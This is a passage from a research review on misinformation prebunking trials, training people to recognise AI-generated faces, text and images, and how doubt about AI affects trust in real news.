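But few people in the treatment group had seen the video. Twitter deliberately made ad targeting imprecise to protect privacy, so only about 30% of the chosen accounts were eligible to see the video, and only about a quarter of those did. At most 7.5% of the sample therefore saw it, and the researchers couldn't tell which accounts these were.

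If the video had made everyone who saw it share 10% fewer links to unreliable sites, the average for the whole treatment group would have fallen by only 0.75%, from 0.470% of posts to about 0.466%. Such a small difference would be very hard to detect. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore attribute the result mainly to poor exposure and do not claim to have shown that inoculation fails to change sharing.

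Comparisons of posts from before and after the campaign showed statistically significant changes in some emotions, but the changes varied with the period compared and sometimes reversed direction. With data this noisy, a researcher who chose the most favorable period could have reported an effect that wasn't there.

Even among people who watch the video, the effect on sharing is likely to be small, because the video can only change the behavior of people who would otherwise have shared something misleading. Many of them share out of political loyalty or habit, and a lesson about manipulation is unlikely to stop them. The rest have to pay attention to the video and then see a misleading post before they forget the lesson. Inoculation might still help people ignore bad content, which a count of their posts wouldn't measure. Google Jigsaw funded this study too.

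None of the three trials reports using AI-made test items. The YouTube headlines came from posts the researchers designed for their earlier experiments. Van der Linden and colleagues describe their Instagram headline as fictitious but don't say AI wrote it. Both Twitter campaigns ran before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

As with other warnings, people who reject more false content after an inoculation may just be rejecting more of everything. The YouTube and Instagram polls can't rule this out because they included no ordinary headlines.

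*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five papers on two online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players pose as fake news producers and win followers with techniques such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a similar but shorter game about COVID-19. Most of the original papers compared average ratings before and after playing and concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation.

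The reanalysis instead measured discrimination separately from response bias. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played one of the inoculation games and by 0.09 among those who played *Tetris* or nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Response bias changed much more, with the tendency to call items false growing by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 in the control groups. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a separate test of the first game, also found that the game made people more likely to call items false and had little or no effect on discrimination.

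Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without making people more suspicious overall. This analysis also separated discrimination from response bias, so the disagreement isn't simply about whether researchers used the right method.

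A third analysis supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, combined individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare two interventions that no experiment tested against each other, as long as both were tested against something else, such as no intervention. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter without improving their discrimination. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination and did not make them stricter. Some participants may already have been able to judge the items better but lacked a reason to try.

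*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation made false information seem less credible (d = −0.36) and true information seem more credible (d = 0.20). General suspicion can't explain the second result, since it should have made true information seem less credible. But inoculation did not reliably reduce people's willingness to share false information.

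*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found an even narrower benefit. An inoculation focused on accuracy slightly improved (by 0.11 standard deviations) people's judgments of false statements that supported delaying climate action. It made no meaningful difference to their judgments of true statements or of false statements that supported climate action.

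Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the analysis of 33 experiments fairly persuasive, partly because the researchers planned it in advance and made their data public. But all the experiments came from the same extended group of researchers. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as unrealistic examples of misinformation, adding more like them wouldn't remove it. Stafford also notes that an independent 2024 study with new data found that people became more skeptical without getting better at telling misinformation from reliable information.

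### How test items can create an improvement

The same training can produce different results depending on which test items researchers choose. If an inoculation only makes people more suspicious, they will probably still accept obviously true headlines, but they may start to reject headlines they were unsure about.

The table shows what would happen in two invented tests. The false items are the same in both, and people initially accept half of them. Suspicion makes every uncertain item seem less true by half a standard deviation but doesn't affect the obvious ones.

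| True items in the test | True items accepted, before and after | False items accepted, before and after | d' before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously true | 98%, then 98% | 50%, then 31% | 2.0, then 2.5 |
| Uncertain | 69%, then 50% | 50%, then 31% | 0.5, then 0.5 |

People seem to have become better at telling true from false in the first test, but in the second, the same suspicion also makes them reject more true items, and their discrimination doesn't change. Measuring discrimination with d' doesn't solve the problem, because suspicion can't lead people to reject the true items in the first test.

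Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think this happened in the largest study they reanalyzed, in which 13,564 people rated three false items and two true ones before and after playing *Bad News*. The chance that a player would rate a random true item above a random false one rose from 88% to 91%. But the true items were plainly reliable, while the false ones were ambiguous. The study also had no control group, so some of the gain might have come from seeing the same items twice.

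Test items can also match the lesson too closely. In Roozenbeek and colleagues' online experiments, every manipulative post used the technique from the video and every neutral post lacked it. This made the technique a perfect cue in the test, like print contrast in the experiments that reversed the truth effect. The technique is a weaker cue in real news, because reputable outlets write sensational headlines too. Van der Linden and colleagues also accept that a message about a genuine threat, such as climate change, can use fear to get attention. Someone who does well in the experiments could therefore improve much less when reading an ordinary feed.

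These problems could explain why Simchon and colleagues found better discrimination, but we can't tell from the number of experiments alone. We would also need to know how realistic the items were and whether the true ones were as difficult to judge as the false ones.

Whether extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common false content is. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 uncertain items like those in the table's second row, and 50 of them are false. After the inoculation, a reader would reject about 10 more false items and 180 more true ones. That might be acceptable to someone choosing a video for the evening, since there are plenty of others, but it would be much worse for someone looking for medical advice. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting good evidence about vaccines can do more harm than believing a false story about 5G towers.

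### A trial with AI-written falsehoods

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote every false claim that participants saw. The researchers first looked for persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed between 2019 and 2024. An AI model labeled up to five tactics in each claim, and two researchers grouped these into 48 strategies and then 13 broader types.

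Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and fear appeared together more often than expected by chance. Guo and colleagues turned these patterns into a briefing they call a playbook.

The percentages measure how common the strategies are in fact-checked claims, not how well they separate false claims from true ones. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims true, so the collection provides little evidence of how often accurate claims use the same strategies. An accurate health warning may also cite an authority and mention a danger. The full briefing therefore included a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't prove a claim false.

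This reminder made a large difference when the researchers tested the briefing on AI models. When the briefing left it out, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at separating true claims from false ones, because it rated the true claims as less believable. With the reminder, it did better than it had with no briefing. People might not react the same way, but the result illustrates how a lesson about manipulation can teach general suspicion.

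The trial with people took place in July 2026 and included 749 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five groups:

- no briefing
- a prompt to consider whether each claim was accurate
- the reminder alone
- the strategies alone
- the full briefing, with both the strategies and the reminder

People who learned the strategies also practiced on three claims and received feedback. Everyone then rated the believability of 20 new claims from 1 to 7. The researchers had compiled seven true claims about recent events from news outlets and official sources. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the other 13, all false, about the same events.

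The main measure was the gap between a person's average rating of true claims and their average rating of false ones. The table shows how much wider this gap was with the full briefing than with no briefing.

| Claims | Increase in the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 points | not statistically significant |
| On unfamiliar topics | 0.42 points | 0.03 to 0.80 |
| On familiar topics | 0.04 points | −0.43 to 0.50 |

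The average gain across all claims, equivalent to 0.15 standard deviations, could easily be due to chance. A trial with about 150 people per group would usually miss an effect that small, and detecting it reliably would take about 700 per group. The trial therefore doesn't show that the briefing works on average, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

A secondary measure was slightly more favorable. The chance that a participant would rate a random true claim above a random false one rose from 76% to 80%. If the ratings follow normal curves, d' rose from about 1.0 to 1.2. The result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers did not adjust it for the number of tests they ran.

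The benefit for unfamiliar topics is plausible because people who can't check a claim against facts they know have to rely more on how it tries to persuade. Guo and colleagues had planned to test whether familiarity mattered, and they found strong evidence that it did (p = 0.0004). But they asked about familiarity after the briefing, and the briefing could have changed how familiar a topic seemed. The size of the gain on unfamiliar claims is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from almost nothing to 0.80 points.

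The briefing did not make people more suspicious of true claims, whose average rating was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. The full briefing lowered ratings of false claims by 0.23 points. This is better than the stricter judgment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found, although the true claims could have been easier to recognize than the false ones. The prompt to consider accuracy did not reliably help, even with unfamiliar claims.

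Participants also explained each rating in their own words. After the full briefing, they named one of the strategies in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% without a briefing. The difference suggests that they remembered some of the lesson, though they rarely mentioned a strategy.

The briefing may be hard to use outside an experiment. About 15% of people in the two groups that learned the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% in the others, mostly while reading the briefing. Those who finished may have been more motivated than people in the other groups. The researchers tested everyone straight after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure whether people would remember it the next day.

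In a separate test with only AI judges, AI-written falsehoods were more believable when the AI writing them knew the strategies, but briefing the judges more than canceled this out.

The trial does not show whether inoculation works as well against AI-written falsehoods as against human-written ones, because AI wrote all the false claims. AI wrote none of the true claims, so participants who noticed a difference in style could have used it to guess which claims were false. People are usually poor at recognizing AI text, so style probably didn't help participants much, but a better design would include true claims written by AI and false ones written by people.

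The claims were also very short, typically under 20 words, which left AI little room to benefit from polished writing. A full article could keep a calm tone, explain its argument clearly and quote invented experts, and a video could add a convincing narrator. The briefing covers appeals to authority and fabricated information, so it might help readers question such an article. But many accurate articles quote experts too, so readers would still have to check whether the experts exist.

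## Can people learn new cues that work?

Prebunking teaches people to recognize manipulation, whether a person or an AI produced it. Other training teaches them to recognize AI-made content by features that remain after flaws like extra fingers and flat voices are gone. Some people learn to spot these features without training because they regularly use AI or study its output. Almost all the research on learning to spot these features is about the content's origin, not its truth or quality.

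### Lessons about visible flaws

Helping people spot deepfakes seems to improve their accuracy a little. In *As good as chance*, Diel and colleagues also pooled 15 estimates from experiments that tried to do this. Average accuracy was 65% (confidence interval 55% to 74%), compared with 56% without help. But some of the methods, such as giving people advice from AI or exaggerating a fake's unnatural features, don't teach people anything they could use on their own. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found that attempts to improve detection had mixed results.

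In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, participants took a five-minute lesson on flaws in AI faces. They saw six AI faces with flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, judged 10 faces with feedback after each, and then looked at the flaws again. Trained participants with ordinary face-recognition ability caught 51% of new AI faces, compared with 31% in a separate untrained group. Among super-recognizers, the figures were 64% and 41%.

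Even with training, the ordinary participants couldn't tell real faces from AI ones. Their d' was −0.07 with training, which is about chance, and −0.49 without it, which is worse than chance. The paper's figures imply that trained participants also mistook slightly more real faces for AI (about 51%, compared with 46%). Training did help the super-recognizers, whose d' was 0.74 with it and 0.02 without it, and it didn't lead them to mistake more real faces for AI.

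In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on flaws in AI-generated pictures of people, such as malformed hands, garbled logos and impossible shadows. The analysts' accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones rose from 72% to 81%. Most of the gain came on real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 28).

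In the lesson, the analysts were told to look for evidence of AI and for anything AI usually can't produce. The second instruction may have given them better reasons to accept a real photograph. But an analyst who learned that AI can't write legible signs would be more likely to trust a fake from a newer model that can.

Practice might explain some of the improvement, because each analyst had already judged 40 images before the lesson. They judged 40 different images after it, and the researchers swapped the two sets for half of the group, which rules out easier images as an explanation.

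Similar help has done less for text and voices, as in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment with feedback and the 12-minute training for Mandarin speakers.

### Lessons about overall impressions

Because a fraudster can discard any AI-generated face with a visible flaw, such as a bad tooth, two newer courses teach people to judge a face as a whole. They build on Miller and colleagues' finding that people often interpret useful cues backwards, for example by taking a sign that a face is AI-generated as a sign that it is real.

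The DISCERN-AI course teaches people to detect AI-generated faces, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). People first learn to reverse their instincts by treating well-proportioned and familiar faces as more likely to be AI-generated and memorable ones as more likely to be real. They then learn cues that they often overlook, such as a very polished image. Finally, they learn to ignore smiles and smooth skin, which don't help. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on the course with 661 people. They did worse than chance at telling real faces from AI-generated ones without the course, and better than chance after it. People who took a shortened version were still above chance 20 days later.

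In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) directed 45 people's attention to qualities of faces without telling them how to use them. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* lists six: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Everyone improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A group that took the test twice without training did not improve in the same way, so practice doesn't explain the gain.

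UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent after less than an hour of training. This fits the description of accuracy nearly doubling only if it started at about 50% or lower, for example if it rose from about 35% to 65%. Some participants became almost perfect.

| What people learned | Length | Result | Tested later? | Tested on an unfamiliar generator? |
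|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in faces | 5 minutes | AI faces caught: 51%, against 31% without training | No | No |
| Flaws in pictures of people | 30 minutes | Accuracy rose from 72% to 81% | No | No |
| DISCERN-AI | 15–20 minutes | Discrimination above chance instead of below it | Yes, after 20 days | No |
| Six qualities of faces | Under an hour | Accuracy nearly doubled | Not yet | Not yet |

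The last column matters most for anyone applying these lessons to a current feed. Overall impressions may remain useful as cues for longer than specific flaws. Scientific American explains that image generators build a new face from patterns shared by the millions of images they learned from, so the result tends to look typical. Correcting teeth and hair would not remove this tendency.

But the three face courses all used faces from StyleGAN generators, and the cues they taught may not work on faces from other models. People who judged faces from newer diffusion models didn't show the same tendency to mistake AI faces for real ones, so teaching them to reverse their instincts could mislead them. A producer can also prompt a current model for an asymmetrical face with an unusual nose.

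### People who learn by using AI

The people who best detected AI text in these studies had experience working with it but had taken no course. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer first asked five freelancers to judge 60 nonfiction articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four did little better than guessing, but one, who edited AI text daily, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well.

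On this first set, the five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly suspected about 4% of the human ones, for a d' of about 3.2. The other four caught 57% and wrongly suspected 52%, for a d' of about 0.1. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles. Their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles they judged in total. They received no feedback and had to explain every answer in writing. The table shows how often their explanations mentioned the most common kinds of clue.

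| Kind of clue | Share of explanations | What they associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", or lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes and few dashes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound alike |
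| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

Inexperienced readers looked for some of the same kinds of clues as frequent AI users but misjudged them. They suspected any unusual word, while frequent users knew which words AI overused. Inexperienced readers also treated correct grammar as a sign of a human author and a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

People who write with AI have an advantage over people who just read a lot online. When they ask a chatbot for a draft, they know where it came from, so each draft is a correctly labeled example. The laboratory experiments on fluency gave participants immediate feedback dozens of times, which ordinary browsing doesn't provide. But the five people in this study were also freelancers who edited or wrote for a living, and close attention to language may have helped them as much as experience with AI. The study was too small to separate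 these explanations.

Some of the experts' clues, such as padding and quoted speakers who all sound alike, are also signs of poor writing. But Russell and colleagues did not test whether the experts could recognize false claims.

### How far do two good raters prove the point?

Two raters in Ramos's review identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy and agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that they could recognize those statements, but two people are too few to show how common the skill is among admissions staff.

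Larger groups of readers did worse. In *Death of the personal statement*, 17 readers of medical school applications identified the author correctly 56% of the time and tended to credit the better essays to people. In *Comparison of Internal Medicine Residency Application Personal Statements Generated by GPT-4*, four experienced faculty reviewers were right 75% of the time, and their accuracy improved with experience. The studies used different prompts and sometimes different models, so the readers' skill may explain only part of the variation. AI statements written from one prompt can be very similar, so a rater who sees many of them could learn the pattern.

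### What a Reddit community looks for

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people practice spotting AI-made content. Some members post an image or video whose origin they know and challenge others to guess. A bot turns the comments into a score after 12 hours and publishes the right answer if the poster supplies it. Anyone who says AI made something has to give a reason.

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, used AI models to classify 10,745 comments that gave reasons. In about 53% of them, the commenter concluded that AI had made the content. The table shows how this share varied with the reason given.

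| What the comment relied on | Share of all comments | Share concluding "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or sound | 3% | 74% |
| Faces, hands or limbs | 9% | 66% |
| Blurring, warping or similar faults | 18% | 66% |
| Objects and setting | 16% | 64% |
| Movement and physics | 13% | 62% |
| Light, shadow or perspective | 6% | 53% |
| Text and fine detail | 9% | 53% |
| Knowledge of how AI fails | 8% | 38% |
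| Personal expertise in the subject | 4% | 35% |
| A search for the original source | 4% | 32% |

These percentages show how people used each cue, not whether the cue worked. For example, people who mentioned hands usually concluded that AI had made the picture, but the table doesn't show how often they were right. People used some cues to support either conclusion. One member took garbled text as proof of AI, and another took legible text as proof of a real photograph. People who knew a subject well, such as nurses or horse owners, more often used their knowledge to defend real content.

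The community's pooled score was right for 72% of the 285 posts with a known answer. It correctly identified 80% of the AI-made posts but mislabeled 33% of the real ones as AI-made, which gives a d' of about 1.3. Individual comments with a clear verdict were right 66% of the time.

Pooling seems to have helped mainly by reducing false alarms. The paper's figures imply that individual comments correctly identified about 78% of AI-made content, almost as much as the community did, but wrongly labeled about 45% of real content as AI-made. The comparison is rough because popular posts contributed many comments and others only one.

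Combining three opinions did not help. The majority was right on 9 of the 20 posts with three explained verdicts, and on 23 of the 27 posts with four or more. Both samples are small, and members could read earlier comments, so their verdicts weren't independent. For example, one member who finds the original photograph can change everyone else's mind.

The forum's 72% is not an estimate of how well people do in an ordinary feed, because members choose difficult posts for each other and only 37% of the challenges came with an answer.

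### Dashes, stock words and smoothness

Many readers now treat long dashes, certain stock words and overly smooth prose as signs of AI writing, but such rules can change quickly. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study associated the dash with human authors, because the 2024 AI models they knew tended to avoid dashes. A reader who has since learned the popular rule would conclude the opposite.

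Other cues have reversed too. In Jakesch and colleagues' study of profiles written by people and by GPT-2 and GPT-3, long words were more common in the human profiles and contractions slightly more common in the AI ones. By 2024, frequent AI users suspected AI when they saw needlessly complex words, and one of them treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This worked until the tests included OpenAI's o1-Pro, which wrote more informally. That user caught at least 87% of AI articles from earlier models but only 17% of those from o1-Pro.

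Grammatical mistakes are an exception, since they pointed to a human author in both studies, but a producer can easily ask a chatbot to include a few.

Specific patterns in AI writing can be very informative while they last. In Russell and colleagues' tests, 63% of GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five experts noticed. Articles by o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people instead, so this cue was already becoming less useful.

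A single stock word is much weaker evidence. Suppose, as a made-up example, that "crucial" appears in 30% of AI articles and 10% of human ones, and AI writes one article in ten. Only a quarter of the articles containing the word would be AI-written, even though it is three times as common in AI articles. The experts did better because they combined many clues. Even so, when they mistook human writing for AI, about 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used words like "delve" or "crucial".

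They couldn't have succeeded by relying on smoothness alone, either. The human articles came from professionally edited publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, so a reader who suspected all polished prose would have mislabeled many of them as AI-generated.

### False accusations

Misjudging a web article does little harm, but a student whose essay is misjudged could be accused of cheating. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and readers judged them as accurately as Russell and colleagues' participants judged articles.

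| Reader | AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly suspected | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced reader | 57 | 465 | 89% |
| One frequent user of AI | 87 | 50 | 37% |

The frequent user's figures are averages across all five experts and all five sets of articles. Requiring a majority of five experts to agree would be much safer, since the majority wrongly accused none of the 150 human authors. But with a sample that size, the true rate of false accusations could still be about 2%, or roughly 20 innocent students in this example. Few schools could ask five experts to read every suspicious essay.

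People writing in a second language could face a higher risk of being wrongly suspected. Someone who learned English mainly from textbooks may write in a neutral tone with formal vocabulary, and inexperienced readers in the study took both as signs of AI. The study's articles were all professionally written in American English, so even the experts' low false-alarm rates may not apply to second-language writers. These writers may also use AI to correct their English, as many researchers now seem to. A reader who correctly notices that AI changed the wording could still wrongly conclude that the writer hadn't done the work.

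When honest writers give up dashes or particular words to avoid suspicion, those features become a stronger sign of AI for a while. This puts more pressure on anyone who still uses them, while people producing junk can remove them with one instruction.

### Can learning keep up with new models?

Russell and colleagues paid each of the five experts $45 for a list of clues to AI writing, combined the lists into a guide and told o1-Pro to write articles that avoided everything in it. A majority vote of the five still identified all 30 articles as AI-written, because following the guide did not remove every pattern. But the experts became less confident. The one who relied on informality caught none of the 30, and another wrongly suspected 23% of the human-written articles in that set.

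Knowledge of one model can carry over to another. Three experts who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles, while a fourth, who relied heavily on stock words, caught only 80% and mistook 30% of the human-written ones for AI. Readers who know many kinds of clue therefore seem less likely to be fooled by a new model than those who rely on one. All the models in these tests date from 2024, so the experts' scores may not hold against current ones.

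Research on faces lags further behind. Dawel and colleagues' study appeared on June 29, 2026 (MacLaurin, 2026, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*), but the newest StyleGAN version in the face-training studies, StyleGAN3, dates from 2021. By the time researchers have designed and tested a lesson and checked that people remember it, producers may have moved on to several newer models.

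Members of r/RealOrAI see new AI content every day and often learn the right answer, so they can learn new cues without waiting for a published course. But between May 2025 and April 2026, they mostly became more suspicious. The odds that they would call a real post AI-made rose by about 16% a month, which hurt people who had posted real photographs and videos. Members also seemed to catch more AI-made posts, though this trend was less certain, and their overall accuracy did not reliably change. The AI content may have become harder to detect over the year, in which case steady accuracy would suggest that members had become more skilled.

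To keep up with new models, training would need fresh examples after each major release, including output from models the students haven't seen before. It would also need plenty of real content that looks suspicious, such as retouched portraits and formal essays by second-language writers, so that students learn when to drop a suspicion.

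## What do people rely on when surface cues fail?

When people can't judge a message or picture from surface cues, they can keep trusting it, doubt everything like it, or find out who is behind it. Few people will ever take a course in spotting AI, so which response most people choose without training matters a great deal.

### Carrying on as before

People rarely seem to suspect AI in a personal message unless someone raises the possibility. For *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 US adults in November 2024 to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers gave four groups different information about them. Participants then rated Alex on 10 traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers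 combined into one score.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

To estimate how strongly people suspected AI, Zhu and Molnar treated an uncertain reader's impression as a weighted average:

I_U = (1 − p) × I_H + p × I_AI

Here I_H is the impression of someone known to have written the message, I_AI is the impression of someone known to have used a chatbot, and p is the probability the reader assigns to chatbot use. For readers told that the sender could have done either, p was 19%. For readers told nothing about AI, the same formula gives a p of about zero, and the upper end of the paper's confidence interval is about 6%.

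A guess of 19% may be reasonable for a single message, although Zhu and Molnar consider even that too low. They note that 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, but participants had done so on an average of only 2.25 of those 14 days, or 16%. The lack of suspicion among people who were told nothing is more striking.

Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment gave the same result seven months later, with 654 people and new messages such as a dating profile. People who often used AI to write their own messages were no more suspicious than others. Frequent users can be very good at recognizing AI text when a researcher asks them to, but that skill won't help if they don't think to use it.

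Both experiments used imaginary situations with nothing at stake. Molnar told Dolan that university instructors are much warier, and that some see AI in writing that may be entirely human. Online bookshops may be another exception. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people trusted AI-written content less when they believed it was mixed with human work, as it is on Amazon.

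### Doubting real content too

Many people doubt real content once they are asked about AI. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. When later asked whether the image was AI-generated, 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said yes, as did 46% of those who saw the AI image without a label. Printing the agency's name under the real photograph lowered the share who thought it was AI-generated only from 47% to 43%.

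Asking the question may have created some of this doubt, especially because it offered no "unsure" option. Before they were asked, participants could sign up for the outlet's newsletter, and between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group did, whichever image they had seen.

People who thought the photograph was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to have signed up, even when it was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives behavior, but they could not assign beliefs at random. People who already disliked the outlet may have been more inclined to call its photograph fake.

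In experiments on news, people also lean slightly towards doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). To measure doubt, the researchers compared how far ratings were from a perfect score, which is 1 for true news and 0 for false news on a scale from 0 to 1. If true news averages 0.60 and false news 0.36, the errors are 0.40 and 0.36, which is a slight lean towards doubt. Across all studies the lean was small (d = 0.32), though it was stronger for headlines shown with pictures.

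This doubt may partly reflect which headlines researchers chose. Most studies took their false items from fact-checking websites, but in three papers that collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared, participants tended to believe too much. The meta-analysis also covers mostly human-made news from before 2024, so it can't show whether AI has made people more doubtful.

People don't doubt all news equally. Pfänder and Altay found that participants were too skeptical of headlines that went against their politics, but not of headlines that suited them. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats this "myside bias" separately from a general tendency to call things false. Someone who says "you can't trust anything now" may mainly distrust news that goes against their politics.

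### Warnings that spread doubt

Efforts to fight misinformation can add to this doubt, as some prebunking seems to do. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024), 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong saw social media posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The table shows how far ratings fell in the US compared with a control group.

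| Posts about | Fall for false claims | Fall for true claims |
|---|---|---|
| A fact-check focused on who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| A fact-check focused on the claim itself | 0.37 | No reliable change |
| Tips for spotting false news | 0.14 | No reliable change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No reliable change | 0.10 |
| Misinformation as a threat | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Misinformation, with a note on how limited it is | 0.27 | 0.13 |

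Fact-checks did much more good than harm by this measure. Alarming news about misinformation lowered belief in true claims almost as much as in false ones, which is a net harm if people see far more true claims than false ones. In Poland, four of the six approaches made people more doubtful of true claims, while in Hong Kong none had a reliable effect. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the US participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

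The study took place in 2022, but newer experiments have tested whether AI content has a similar effect. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants AI-generated videos, clearly disclosed as such, before showing everyone real ones. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about the real videos and less confidence in their own judgments. The experiment was small, and doubt reported right after watching AI videos may not last.

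In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect AI images without making them more suspicious of real ones. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study whose training did increase suspicion, possibly because it included no real faces.

### What constant doubt costs

Doubting everything takes effort. In an August 2026 article from UC Davis, communication researcher Cindy Shen says that believing what we see used to save mental effort, and that making skepticism the default is "so inefficient". Spending 30 seconds checking each of 200 posts a day would take an hour and 40 minutes.

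Shen compares the problem to a reservoir that a few people can pollute for everyone. In her view, telling each user to be more careful shifts responsibility away from the platforms, which may profit from the engagement that misinformation brings. Her studies in the article measured other things, such as what reveals that an image is AI-generated, and did not test this argument.

Doubt also makes it easier to dismiss real evidence. In February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). President Trump suggested that the missile might not have been American, and Iran released video as evidence that it was. People who dismiss all such footage as possibly fake lose one way to find out who was responsible.

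Fakes can also support a false claim that a real event was staged. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) reports that after a man attacked Representative Ilhan Omar at a town hall, Trump falsely suggested that she had staged it. Within a day, AI-generated pictures of her posing with the man were circulating.

Liars can benefit from this uncertainty, an effect called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) through five experiments with more than 15,000 US adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when participants had seen it on video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may now be easier to deny.

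### Turning to a trusted newspaper

If people can't tell real pictures from fake ones, they might rely more on a publisher that checks them. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. One asked them to pick the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs, and the other asked in which countries similar pictures were taken.

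People answered 28% of the questions on the AI quiz correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. On the other quiz, they answered 88% correctly. Those who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news outlets and social media, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations.

Yet over the next three days, their visits to the newspaper's website rose by 2.5% compared with the other group's. The increase came from people who already read it heavily, and it was no longer statistically reliable after the fifth day. Five months later, though, about 1.1 percentage points more of the AI quiz group than of the other group still subscribed, which means about a third fewer had canceled.

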